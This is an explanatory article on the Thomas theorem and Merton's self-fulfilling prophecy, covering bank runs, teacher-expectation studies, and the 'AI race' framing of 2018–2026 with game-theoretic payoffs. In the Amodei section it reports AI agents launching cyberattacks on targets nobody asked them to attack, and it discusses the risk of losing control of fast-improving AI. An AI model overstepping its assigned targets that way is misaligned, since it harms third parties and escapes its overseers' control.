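# The Thomas theorem: situations defined as real are real in their consequences

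## The 1928 sentence and what it claimed

The Thomas theorem is the sociological proposition that people act on what they believe their circumstances to be, and that their actions have real consequences even when the belief is false. Sociologists usually quote the 1928 wording: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The sentence comes from Thomas and Thomas's *The Child in America*, a long book about difficult children, where it was meant more narrowly to defend the use of case histories and life stories as evidence.

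William Isaac Thomas (1863–1947) taught at the University of Chicago until 1918 and became known for *The Polish Peasant in Europe and America*, a five-volume study written with the philosopher Florian Znaniecki. Dorothy Swaine Thomas (1899–1977), by contrast, was a statistician by inclination, with a London doctorate on how marriage, pauperism and crime move with the business cycle. Bannister (1998) writes in *Dorothy Swain Thomas* that the two met in 1926, when she was twenty-seven and he was sixty-three, and that she became his research assistant. Their shared surname was a coincidence; they did not marry until 1935. In 1952 she became the first woman elected president of the American Sociological Association.

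Their book surveyed what Americans were doing about children who misbehaved. It opens with forty-six illustrations of maladjustment, moves on to juvenile courts, reformatories, foster homes and child-guidance clinics, and then reviews the research, from intelligence testing to psychiatry. May, reviewing the book at the time in *A Study of the Child in America*, noted that more than half of its pages are direct quotation. Zorbaugh, in his review *A Standard Reference*, expected social workers and judges to use it for years. Neither reviewer mentioned the sentence for which the book is now remembered.

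### The definition of the situation

The verb "define" in the sentence has a meaning that W. I. Thomas had worked out earlier, in *The Unadjusted Girl* (Thomas, 1923). He began by contrasting simple and complex animals. A small crustacean flees strychnine and rushes at beef juice much as iron filings move towards a magnet, and it cannot change how it responds. A higher animal, such as a dog or a person, remembers being hurt after following an impulse and may hold back the next time. In human beings, this power of inhibition allows "a stage of examination and deliberation" between the stimulus and the act, which Thomas called the definition of the situation. He used the phrase for the process of assessing circumstances, but it soon came to cover the result as well, which is what a person or group takes their circumstances to be and then acts on.

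People do not define situations alone. Thomas wrote that a child is born into a group that has already defined the general types of situation and set rules of conduct for them. The family teaches these definitions first, with instructions such as "Sit up straight" and "Mind your mother", followed by playmates, school, Sunday school and gossip. A Polish peasant once told Thomas that a neighbourhood extends as far as a man is talked about. The individual's own definitions favour pleasure and new experience, while society's favour safety and dependability, and the two compete. Thomas described morality itself as the definition of the situation that a society generally accepts.

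*The Child in America* centres on the same conflict. As May reads it, its major premise is that children act on impulse while adults have learned to inhibit theirs, so adults see any departure from the adult norm as "naughty" or "incorrigible".

Thomas's former student Bogardus explains in *The Sociology of William I. Thomas* that a situation, as *The Polish Peasant* describes it, includes objective conditions, the attitudes people bring, and the conception they form of both. The objective conditions remain part of this scheme throughout, so it would be a mistake to read the 1928 sentence as claiming that definitions are all there is.

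### The prisoner at Dannemora

The sentence is on page 572, in the closing chapter on method, which Brock University's *A Thomas Bibliography and related documents* identifies as chapter 13, "The Methodology of Behavior Study". In most of the chapter, Thomas and Thomas urge researchers to stop arguing about instincts and original nature and to record how people behave in specified situations, with statistical comparison where the data allow. The sociologist Kimball Young, who later studied the chapter closely, noted that this respect for statistics was new in W. I. Thomas's work. In *Contributions of William Isaac Thomas to Sociology IV*, Young describes the chapter as a shift in both standpoint and method.

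Personal documents such as psychiatric reports, case records and autobiographies (the chapter's term is "behavior documents") pose an obvious difficulty for such a programme because they are full of self-justification and error. Anyone who wants to study behaviour scientifically needs a reason to use them.

Thomas and Thomas gave two answers. The first is that a good record follows a life through time, which statistics does badly. The reader can watch traits emerge and see how other people's attitudes shaped them. The second, which leads to the famous sentence, is that a document can be useful even if it is untrue, as they granted such documents often are. Someone with a delusion of persecution writes an account about as far from objective reality as possible. But the account shows how he sees things, and because he acts "as if" they were so, his error is part of the data for a student of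 behaviour.

They then took an extreme case. The warden of Dannemora prison, in New York State, had refused to obey a court order to send an inmate outside the walls, saying the man was too dangerous. The inmate had killed several people who had a habit of talking to themselves in the street, because he saw their lips move and imagined that they were calling him vile names. The sentence about defining situations as real comes directly after this story, as its moral.

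The case has three parts that are easy to confuse. The first is the man's belief that strangers were insulting him. The second is what he did because of that belief, and as a result people died, he went to prison and a warden defied a court. The third is what the strangers were actually doing. They were muttering to themselves, and killing them did not make his belief true.

The claim is that beliefs have effects, not that they come true. The sentence is easy to misread because "they are real" seems to describe the situations themselves, and a hurried reader may miss the limiting phrase "in their consequences." In the Dannemora case, the situation was real only in its consequences.

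The consequences also do not have to resemble the belief. A man who walks onto a frozen lake because he believes it is solid is acting on his definition of the situation. If the ice is thin and he drowns, his death is a real consequence of the belief and also shows that it was false. Thomas and Thomas allowed for this immediately after the sentence, where they told the investigator to study the whole context, including both the situation as it exists in verifiable terms and the situation as it seemed to the people in it. The investigator needs both to explain why the man walked onto the ice and why he drowned.

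They were also wary of the documents they were defending. Young reports their complaint that researchers had been generalising from the records of delinquents without asking how often other people had the same experiences. A life story can reveal what one man believed before he acted, but comparison groups are needed to find out whether such beliefs usually lead to such acts. The Dannemora story is a single second-hand case, so it does not show this.

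### Why "theorem"

The Thomas sentence is better described as an empirical generalisation than as a theorem in the mathematical sense, since nobody has derived it from axioms or earlier theorems. Its terms are loose ("consequences" could cover anything from a blush to a massacre), and the Thomases supported it on the page with an anecdote. It also serves as advice to find out what people thought was going on before explaining what they did. As a strict universal law it would need qualifying, because people hold plenty of beliefs that they never act on.

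The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the sentence the Thomas theorem in a 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that makes itself true. He conceded in the same passage that it lacks the sweep and precision of a Newtonian theorem, but he defended the comparison because he thought the idea was relevant to many, perhaps most, social processes. He used "theorem" as a compliment, to mean a sound idea with a great many applications. The word has probably made the sentence seem more rigorous than its authors ever claimed it was.

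The idea was hardly new. George Herbert Mead, whom the American Sociological Association's *William I. Thomas* names among Thomas's teachers and friends, told his students that a thing does not function as true in a community unless the community recognises it as true. The two remarks are closely similar, but Mead was speaking of truths that people fail to recognise, whereas the Thomas sentence concerns things that people take to be real, whether or not they are. Neither remark implies the other. The Thomas sentence is consistent with unrecognised things having real consequences, as when a germ that nobody believes in kills people.

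Much earlier, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus taught that what disturbs people is their judgements about things, not the things themselves. He argued that if death were terrible in itself, Socrates would have found it so. Epictetus wanted to relieve distress by correcting the judgement behind it. Thomas and Thomas were trying here to explain conduct, and an uncorrected judgement is just as useful for explaining conduct as a corrected one.

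### From page 572 to the textbooks

Young did much to circulate the sentence through his textbooks of 1930 and 1931. He admired W. I. Thomas in particular. Bogardus records that a 1931 volume on social attitudes that Young edited carried a dedication to Thomas from "former students and colleagues". Merton's essay then named the sentence and brought it to far more readers.

In his later article, Young applied the sentence, which had first illustrated one prisoner's delusion, to the "beliefs, fictions, myths, and legends which men accept", which whole societies hold in common. This was a fair extension, and Thomas and Thomas had partly invited it by closing their chapter with the hope that someone would study mob action and war hysteria. But when thousands of people act on a shared belief, their actions can sometimes change the thing the belief is about, which the prisoner's actions could not.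 Readers who met the sentence only in its wider use could easily suppose that it had always been about beliefs coming true.

The sociologist R. S. Smith drew a "cautionary tale" from scholars' handling of the sentence. In Smith's view, they had strayed too far from documenting their sources, and one of the sentence's two authors had lost credit as a result.

### Who wrote it

Even a careful reader can overlook one of the two authors, as Young does in his article. He quotes a long extract from page 572 with the words "as the authors put it", but a few lines later he introduces the famous sentence, from the same page, with "As Thomas puts it". Merton also credited the sentence to W. I. Thomas alone in 1948.

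Merton defended that attribution at length in *The Thomas Theorem and The Matthew Effect* (*Social Forces*, 1995). The Matthew effect is his term for the tendency of famous scientists to get credit that lesser-known colleagues have earned, and he was answering the charge that his attribution was an example of it. His best evidence was a letter Dorothy Swaine Thomas had sent him late in her life, which he reproduced. She told him that her share of the book was the statistical part and that the concept of defining the situation was W. I.'s.

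This is strong testimony because she had the most to lose by it, and it fits what else is known of her. Young says that W. I. collected most of the material and that she helped mainly with statistics. Bannister quotes her as saying that W. I. convinced her of the importance of the behaviour document, and adds that she later admitted giving case studies little more than "verbal recognition". Still, she was writing about her late husband decades after the event, and her statement about whose concept it was does not quite settle who wrote the sentence.

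Andrew Abbott, a Chicago sociologist, has tried to close that gap. In the biography he wrote for the American Sociological Association, he treats her claim to the dictum as one of several myths about Thomas and points out that its phrasing appears in W. I.'s work before the two met. If that is right, she could at most have helped polish it.

Smith disagreed. He judged the evidence for W. I.'s sole authorship far from conclusive and held that the sentence belongs to both W. I. and Dorothy Thomas, since both names are on the title page. He also found it ironic that Merton, who had spent much of his career studying how scientists cite one another, was partly responsible for her lack of credit.

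The two sides are partly answering different questions. The case for W. I. Thomas as the source of the idea is close to decisive, since he published it three years before he met Dorothy Thomas. He is also the likelier writer of the twelve-word sentence, though no one has produced a draft. But a citation does not normally depend on knowing which co-author wrote a particular sentence, and the chapter's insistence on statistics and control groups reflects her training as well as his. Smith's rule is therefore the better one for footnotes. Following it does not weaken W. I. Thomas's claim to the concept, which rests on his 1923 book.

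## Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy of 1948 and later tests of it

The Dannemora prisoner's belief had terrible effects but never came true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) examined cases in which acting on a false belief makes it true. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, wrote the essay for the general readers of the *Antioch Review*. Most of it concerns racial and religious prejudice in the United States, though people now remember it for a short parable near the start about a bank failure.

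Merton described a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the originally false idea come true. The prisoner's belief was false and led to new behaviour, but that behaviour did not make it true. Predictions about Halley's comet, which Merton used as a contrast, are not self-fulfilling either, because nothing people do in response to them alters its orbit.

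The word "prophecy" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to announce the belief and it can be about the present ("this bank is insolvent") as well as the future.

### The bank, the unions and the war

Merton's bank is the fictional Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 under its president, Cartwright Millingville. One Wednesday he notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although their usual payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. As anxious depositors join the queue, its growing length alarms others, and the bank fails. Merton could stipulate that the bank was sound before the rumour because he invented it, but researchers can seldom be sure of this in real cases.

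Merton's main historical case was the exclusion of Black workers from trade unions after the First World War. Many white unionists kept them out, believing that Black workers did not understand collective bargaining, would accept low wages and would break strikes. Thousands of Black workers, unemployed and shut out of many kinds of jobs, then took the work that employers offered them during strikes. Unionists who had favoured exclusion could now point to Black strikebreakers as their reason for it.

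Merton argued that excluding Black workers from unions had caused their strikebreaking. His evidence was that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. He gave no figures, and much else changed in American labour relations over the same decades, so this is suggestive at best. It is still the right sort of evidence, because it concerns what people did after the definition of the situation had changed.

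The prophecy also came true only in part. Exclusion produced strikebreakers, but it did not make workers opposed to unions by nature, as the unionists believed they were. If it had, admitting them would not have helped. Merton called such charges "only speciously true". He gave a similar example from Mississippi, which spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. A politician from that state who cited the shortage of Black doctors as proof of inferiority was citing a shortage the state had helped cause.

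Merton discusses war in only a few lines. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Their representatives grow estranged, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the stockpiles grow until the expectation of war "helps create the actuality". The word "helps" makes the expectation only a contributing cause. Merton's first condition, that the belief be false at first, is harder to check here than in his other examples, because someone would have to know that peace would have lasted without the belief, and leaders who think a war is coming may have good grounds for thinking so.

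### The reign of error

When a prophecy fulfils itself, the prophet can cite events as proof that he was right, which leads to what Merton called a "reign of error". Whoever started the rumour about the Last National Bank looks well informed by Thursday night, even though the bank would have survived for years if he had kept quiet. In the union case, exclusion produces the evidence used to justify further exclusion, so a fair-minded member can hold the prejudice while believing he has merely observed the facts.

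A self-fulfilling prophecy and an ordinary correct forecast both match the outcome, so comparing predictions with outcomes cannot distinguish them. Researchers must either know how things stood before anyone acted on the belief, for example from the bank's books on the Tuesday before the run, or compare the case with a similar one in which people did not hold the belief.

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it does not come true. He called this the "suicidal prophecy", though it is now better known as the self-defeating prophecy. He did not pursue it there and referred readers to his 1936 essay. For example, a forecast of terrible holiday traffic may keep enough drivers at home to leave the roads clear. The forecaster may then look foolish despite having been right about what would otherwise have happened. The record is misleading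 in this case too, because a heeded warning and a false alarm can both end with nothing happening.

### A bank run in numbers

A small balance sheet, which Merton did not include, shows how the mechanism works in his bank example. Suppose that 100 depositors each hold $1,000, so the bank owes them $100,000. It has $30,000 in cash and $80,000 in loans. The borrowers will repay in full over time, but the bank would get only half the loans' value if it had to sell them at once. The bank is solvent because its assets exceed its debts by $10,000.

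The bank has enough cash to pay the first 30 people who withdraw. For each person after that, it has to sell $2,000 of loans to raise $1,000. If *w* people withdraw and *w* is between 30 and 70, the bank keeps loans worth 80,000 − 2,000(*w* − 30) dollars and still owes 1,000(100 − *w*) dollars to those who waited. The loans cover the debt only if *w* is 40 or less. The table assumes that the people who wait share whatever the remaining loans eventually bring in.

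| Withdrawals | Loans left | Owed to those who wait | Each of them receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $80,000 | $70,000 | $1,000 |
| 40 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $800 |
| 60 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $500 |
| 70 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

If all 100 depositors come at once, a hurried sale raises only $70,000, so the bank can pay only 70 of them. The sale destroys $40,000 of value. The owners lose $10,000 of that, and the last 30 people in the queue lose the rest.

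Suppose some of a bank's 100 depositors believe it cannot pay everyone, and they withdraw their money. If 25 do this, the belief stays false and the other 75 lose nothing by ignoring it, but if 60 do, it comes true. The bank is the same in both cases, so whether the belief comes true depends on how many depositors share it.

Even a depositor who has read the bank's accounts and knows the rumour is false can lose her money. If she expects more than 40 others to withdraw, she does better to withdraw too, which helps ruin a bank she knows is sound. Telling her the truth about the bank is not enough, because she also needs to be confident that the other depositors will leave their money in.

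A false belief can come true only if the facts allow it. The number 40 depends on the bank's balance sheet, not on beliefs. With $60,000 in cash and $50,000 in loans, the same bank would be worth just as much on paper but could survive 70 withdrawals. With $90,000 in cash and $20,000 in loans, it could pay all 100 depositors, and no rumour could make it default.

### Changing institutions instead of preaching

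Merton thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends when people abandon the definition that started it, but he doubted that anyone could simply talk them out of it, just as telling a paranoiac that his delusions are groundless does not cure him. He was equally sceptical about educational campaigns against racial prejudice. He pointed out that many teachers shared the prejudice, and asked how long a teacher in Alabama or Mississippi who challenged it would keep the job. He proposed changing the institutions that give people reason to act on such beliefs.

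Merton's best example was banking. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s. The average rose to 2,276 in the four years around the Crash of 1929, then fell to 28 in the twelve years after the government set up the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and passed other banking laws.

The worked example shows why insurance should help. If the government guarantees every deposit, the depositor who waits gets her $1,000 whether ten people withdraw or all 100 do, so she has no reason to queue even if she believes the rumour. Insurance can therefore prevent a run without changing what depositors believe. It can also cost very little. If the guarantee prevents the run, the insurer pays nothing, whereas if all 100 ran anyway it would owe $30,000 to the last 30.

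Merton's figures do not isolate the effect of insurance, because other laws took effect with it and many of the weakest banks had already disappeared. Runs also do not explain every suspension, since hundreds of banks closed "quietly" each year during the prosperity of the 1920s. Even so, 28 suspensions a year is more than 95 per cent below the average for that decade, so the fall is more than a recovery from the Crash.

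He also reported early results from Hilltown, a housing project in Pittsburgh where half the families were Black and half were white. Only one in 25 of the white residents had expected relations between the races to run smoothly, while one in five had expected serious trouble. Three in four of the most apprehensive white residents later found that the races got along fairly well. Merton credited the way the project was set up and run for keeping these fears from fulfilling themselves. He concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies operate "only in the absence of deliberate institutional controls". That is too strong, since schools have many such controls and researchers have still found small self-fulfilling prophecies there.

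### False popularity in a music market

Nobody can repeat the bank run of 1932 without the rumour, but the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts did something close to that in an experiment described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They built a website where 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and download the ones they liked.

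Once a real ranking had formed, the researchers inverted it by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. From then on, the counts recorded real downloads again. Other participants used a version of the market with unaltered counts. The design fits Merton's conditions well because the researchers knew the displayed popularity was false, and the unaltered market showed roughly what would have happened without the false counts.

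For most songs, the prophecy was self-fulfilling, and false popularity or unpopularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and led participants to download fewer songs overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a later article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes one way such a recovery can happen. Many people pick whatever is most popular, but a substantial number resist and choose what is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option gains ground until it leads.

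A bank run does not correct itself in this way. Anyone can test a song by playing it for a few minutes, but a depositor who tests a rumour by waiting may lose her savings. Withdrawals beyond the bank's available cash also weaken it, whereas downloading a bad song does not improve it. Results from the music market may therefore understate the effects of false beliefs where the stakes are high and checking is risky. Salganik and Watts called their results "partial and speculative".

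### What teachers expect

In the most famous test, reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to bloom intellectually. Over the school year, the "bloomers" gained about 12 IQ points on average and the other pupils about 8, with the largest differences in the youngest classes. Many people thought this explained why disadvantaged children did badly at school.

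The difference between the bloomers and the other children disappears without five bloomers whose gains are hard to believe. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, lists all five, including one whose IQ score rose from 17 to 110 and another whose score rose from 113 to 211. A child who really had an IQ of 17 would probably not have been in an ordinary class. Rosenthal soon tried the experiment at another school and found no benefit, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021).

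About a third of the many later studies by other researchers found a self-fulfilling prophecy. Critics took this as failure, but defenders correctly replied that chance alone would produce a positive result only about one time in twenty. In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin pooled 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another, in classrooms and elsewhere, and found an average effect equal to a correlation of about 0.30. Effects on intelligence were harder to find. Raudenbush (1984) reports an analysis by Smith in which high expectations raised achievement by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), but IQ by only 0.16.

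These experiments deliberately misled teachers, who usually form their expectations after seeing a child's earlier marks and work. To study expectations without deception, researchers measured them early in the year and pupils' achievement late in the year, adjusting for earlier achievement, background and often motivation. Jussim puts the typical effect in these studies at 0.1 to 0.2. On a test scaled like an IQ test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a teacher whose expectation is one standard deviation higher would add roughly 1.5 to 3 points.

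Teachers' expectations predicted achievement much better than that. Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of their predictive power to accuracy and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecy. An accurate expectation fails Merton's first condition, so a teacher who correctly expects a strong pupil to do well has not made a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Marks are harder to interpret because the teacher awards them. A teacher who overrates a pupil may give the same essay a higher mark even though the pupil has learned nothing more. Jussim counts this as bias, since the expectation is confirmed only in the teacher's judgement. This bias probably explains why expectations predict marks better than they predict standardised test scores. Researchers who relied on marks alone could easily mistake it for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

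The fullest assessment is by Jussim and Kent Harber, who reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005). They concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are usually small, and that they may fade over time more often than they build up. This supports Rosenthal and Jacobson's basic claim that a teacher's false expectation can change what a pupil achieves. Jussim and Harber found the evidence unclear for the more striking claim that it can change a pupil's intelligence. In a later chapter, *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim argued that even the 1968 results, taken at face value, showed effects that were "weak, fragile, and fleeting".

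Self-fulfilling prophecies are weak in the average classroom, but Jussim and Harber thought that powerful ones might occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. Jussim reports that some of the largest effects on record involve Black pupils, poorer pupils and pupils with a history of low achievement. Merton may therefore have been right to look for self-fulfilling prophecies in race relations. But the same research also suggests that high expectations help pupils more than low expectations harm them, which fits less well with his emphasis on fears that come true.

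### Conditions that nobody defines as real

In "Social Knowledge and Public Policy" (1975), Merton warned against taking the Thomas theorem too far, into a pure subjectivism in which only people's definitions matter. He added a counterpart to the theorem, that real conditions have real consequences even if nobody defines them as real.

The bank example illustrates his point. Suppose there is no rumour and every depositor trusts the bank, but half the borrowers have gone broke, so the $80,000 of loans will never bring in more than $40,000. Nobody rushes to withdraw money, but the bank still has only $70,000 to meet debts of $100,000, the same as if all 100 depositors had run. Their confidence does not cover the $30,000 shortfall.

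## The AI race as a belief that may create itself, 2018 to 2026

Calling AI development a race treats it as a contest between states or companies in which falling behind means losing. Critics argue that people who describe it this way help to bring the contest about. The spiral they describe is similar to that of Merton's two nations, which armed because each expected war.

The race begins when one government believes that another is rushing to build powerful AI. It speeds up its own work and drops precautions that take time, such as long safety tests before release. The other government notices, decides that being slower is too risky, and drops its precautions too. Each can cite the other's haste as the reason for its own, even if neither would have hurried without the original belief.

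Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for other ways of describing the rush to AI that might encourage cooperation. But they thought the narrative "also reflects real shifts in strategy", since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it meant to lead the world. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, was blunter, calling the arms-race narrative a mistaken view of AI's risks that introduces significant new ones.

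### The missile gap and the German bomb

In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a first strike. They pushed for a crash programme to catch up. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, contrasts this "missile gap" with a 1961 intelligence estimate that counted four Soviet missiles, all at one site, and about forty American ones. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their doubts got little attention.

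The missile gap is a doubtful example of a self-fulfilling prophecy because it meets only two of Merton's three conditions. The belief was false and it changed what Americans did, but their crash programme did not give the Soviet Union the lead they had feared. The gap is still a good example of the Thomas theorem, because the programme hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

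The atomic bomb is a closer fit, because a mistaken fear of a German bomb helped to produce a Soviet one. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get there first. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his advisers expected it to take three or four years. Soviet spies stole secrets from the American project, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

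The Bulletin article nevertheless concludes that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Acting on a false belief can be reasonable when the truth is hard to discover and the consequences of being wrong are very serious. The truth may be especially hard to discover with AI, because outsiders cannot count software as they can missiles, and a government can fake progress fairly easily.

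### When beliefs about the rival decide the outcome

A simple game shows when the critics' argument holds. Two sides each choose restraint or racing without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same ones. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Other side restrains itself | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 1 |
| Racing | 3 in one version, 5 in the other | 2 |

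Let *p* be the chance that the other side will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. If racing alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so a side should restrain itself whenever it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Suppose each side starts out 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold back and receive 4. Then a run of alarming speeches lowers each side's confidence to 40 per cent. Racing now has an expected payoff of 2.4 and restraint 2.2, so both race and receive 2. Only their beliefs about each other have changed, but each now sees a rival that really is racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who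 each settle for a hare if they doubt their partner.

If racing alone has a payoff of 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other side holds back. This is 1 more than the expected payoff from restraint, whatever *p* is. Each side does better to race even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so trusting its rival more would not change its choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who predicts in this situation that the other side will race is making an accurate forecast, so Merton's first condition is not met.

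The choice also depends on *t*, the payoff a side expects from racing alone. As long as *t* is below 4, restraint is the better choice only if a side puts the chance of the other's restraint at 1/(5 − *t*) or more, which is 67 per cent when *t* is 3.5. A government that becomes convinced that the winner takes everything may raise its estimate of *t* from 3 to 5, and then no reassurance about its rival will slow it down. If that estimate is wrong, both sides will race even though the game was really a stag hunt.

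The remedies differ as well. In a stag hunt, inspections can be enough, because each side wants to hold back once it can see the other doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the sides have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would cut that payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Racing without being in a race

In both versions of the game, the two sides can end up racing and receiving 2 each, so an observer who sees them racing cannot tell which game they are playing. This helps explain a distinction that the AI forecaster Katja Grace makes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but denies that this makes it an arms race, because going fast may not serve even their selfish interests. She compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

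The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. Both arguments depend on the payoffs, and the fact that people are racing does not show what the payoffs are. Grace instead compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

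The game reflects her point if the payoff for racing alone is 5 when the resulting AI stays under control and 0 when it does not, with the other payoffs unchanged. With a 40 per cent chance of losing control, the average payoff for racing alone is 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. With a 10 per cent chance, the average is 4.5, and racing remains the better choice. Two governments with the same view of each other may therefore disagree about racing if they disagree about how controllable AI is.

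Supporters of racing usually assume that the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing, explains that on this view a state should avoid rules that slow its own most advanced AI and should try to slow its competitors. Coming second is much less frightening if no decisive advantage is at stake.

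*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the same assumption is a reason not to race. AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its builders would be most likely to lose control of it. The paper concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", or a stag hunt in the terms used here, in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. But this holds only for governments that take the danger of losing control seriously. A government that thinks the danger is small will still expect a payoff close to 5.

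### How the race became official language

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay "Situational Awareness", which includes a chapter titled "The free world must prevail". Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how the narrative that a race was already under way had by then taken hold in the United States.

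In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was competitive with American ones and seemed to use far less computing power. Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front. In July the White House published its national AI plan, titled "Winning the Race".

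Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Their clearest example is the Nvidia H800, a less capable chip that American export rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s. Officials in Washington took its success as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. Xinhua took it as evidence that controls only push Chinese companies to innovate on their own. These conclusions contradict each other, but both lead to more rivalry.

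Public discussion differed from the official story. Liu and Widder found that Reddit users associated the chip mainly with Nvidia's share price, while engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Their comparison shows how officials fitted the same event into two opposing stories, but it cannot show how much of the spending or how many of the controls would have come anyway. Companies had commercial reasons to build, and the United States had restricted chip exports before R1 appeared.

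### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Evaluators matter in a stag hunt because they let each side check that the other is holding back.

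Amodei said that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a limit that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. If they were six months ahead, for example, they could give up six months. He reasoned that the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were preventing, and that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

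In the game, this limit protects the United States from the payoff of 1 for showing restraint while its rival races. But a slowdown that ends before China can overtake may not look much like restraint to Beijing. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's remarks by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. China's government has an interest in making this argument because it wants fewer American restrictions, but the argument could still be right.

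The objection in Washington was that Amodei had conceded too much. Chen also reports that President Trump, asked about slowing down, replied that the United States was leading China and that whoever won the AI race "wins". Those who agreed with Trump held the view expressed in the headline of a column by Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The political scientist Dave Karpf thought the more important race was among American companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. If Karpf is right, better relations with China would remove only part of the pressure to hurry, because the companies would still be competing for customers and investors.

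Amodei kept the same position on China over the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he supported both cooperation with China on safety and continued export controls.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

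At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

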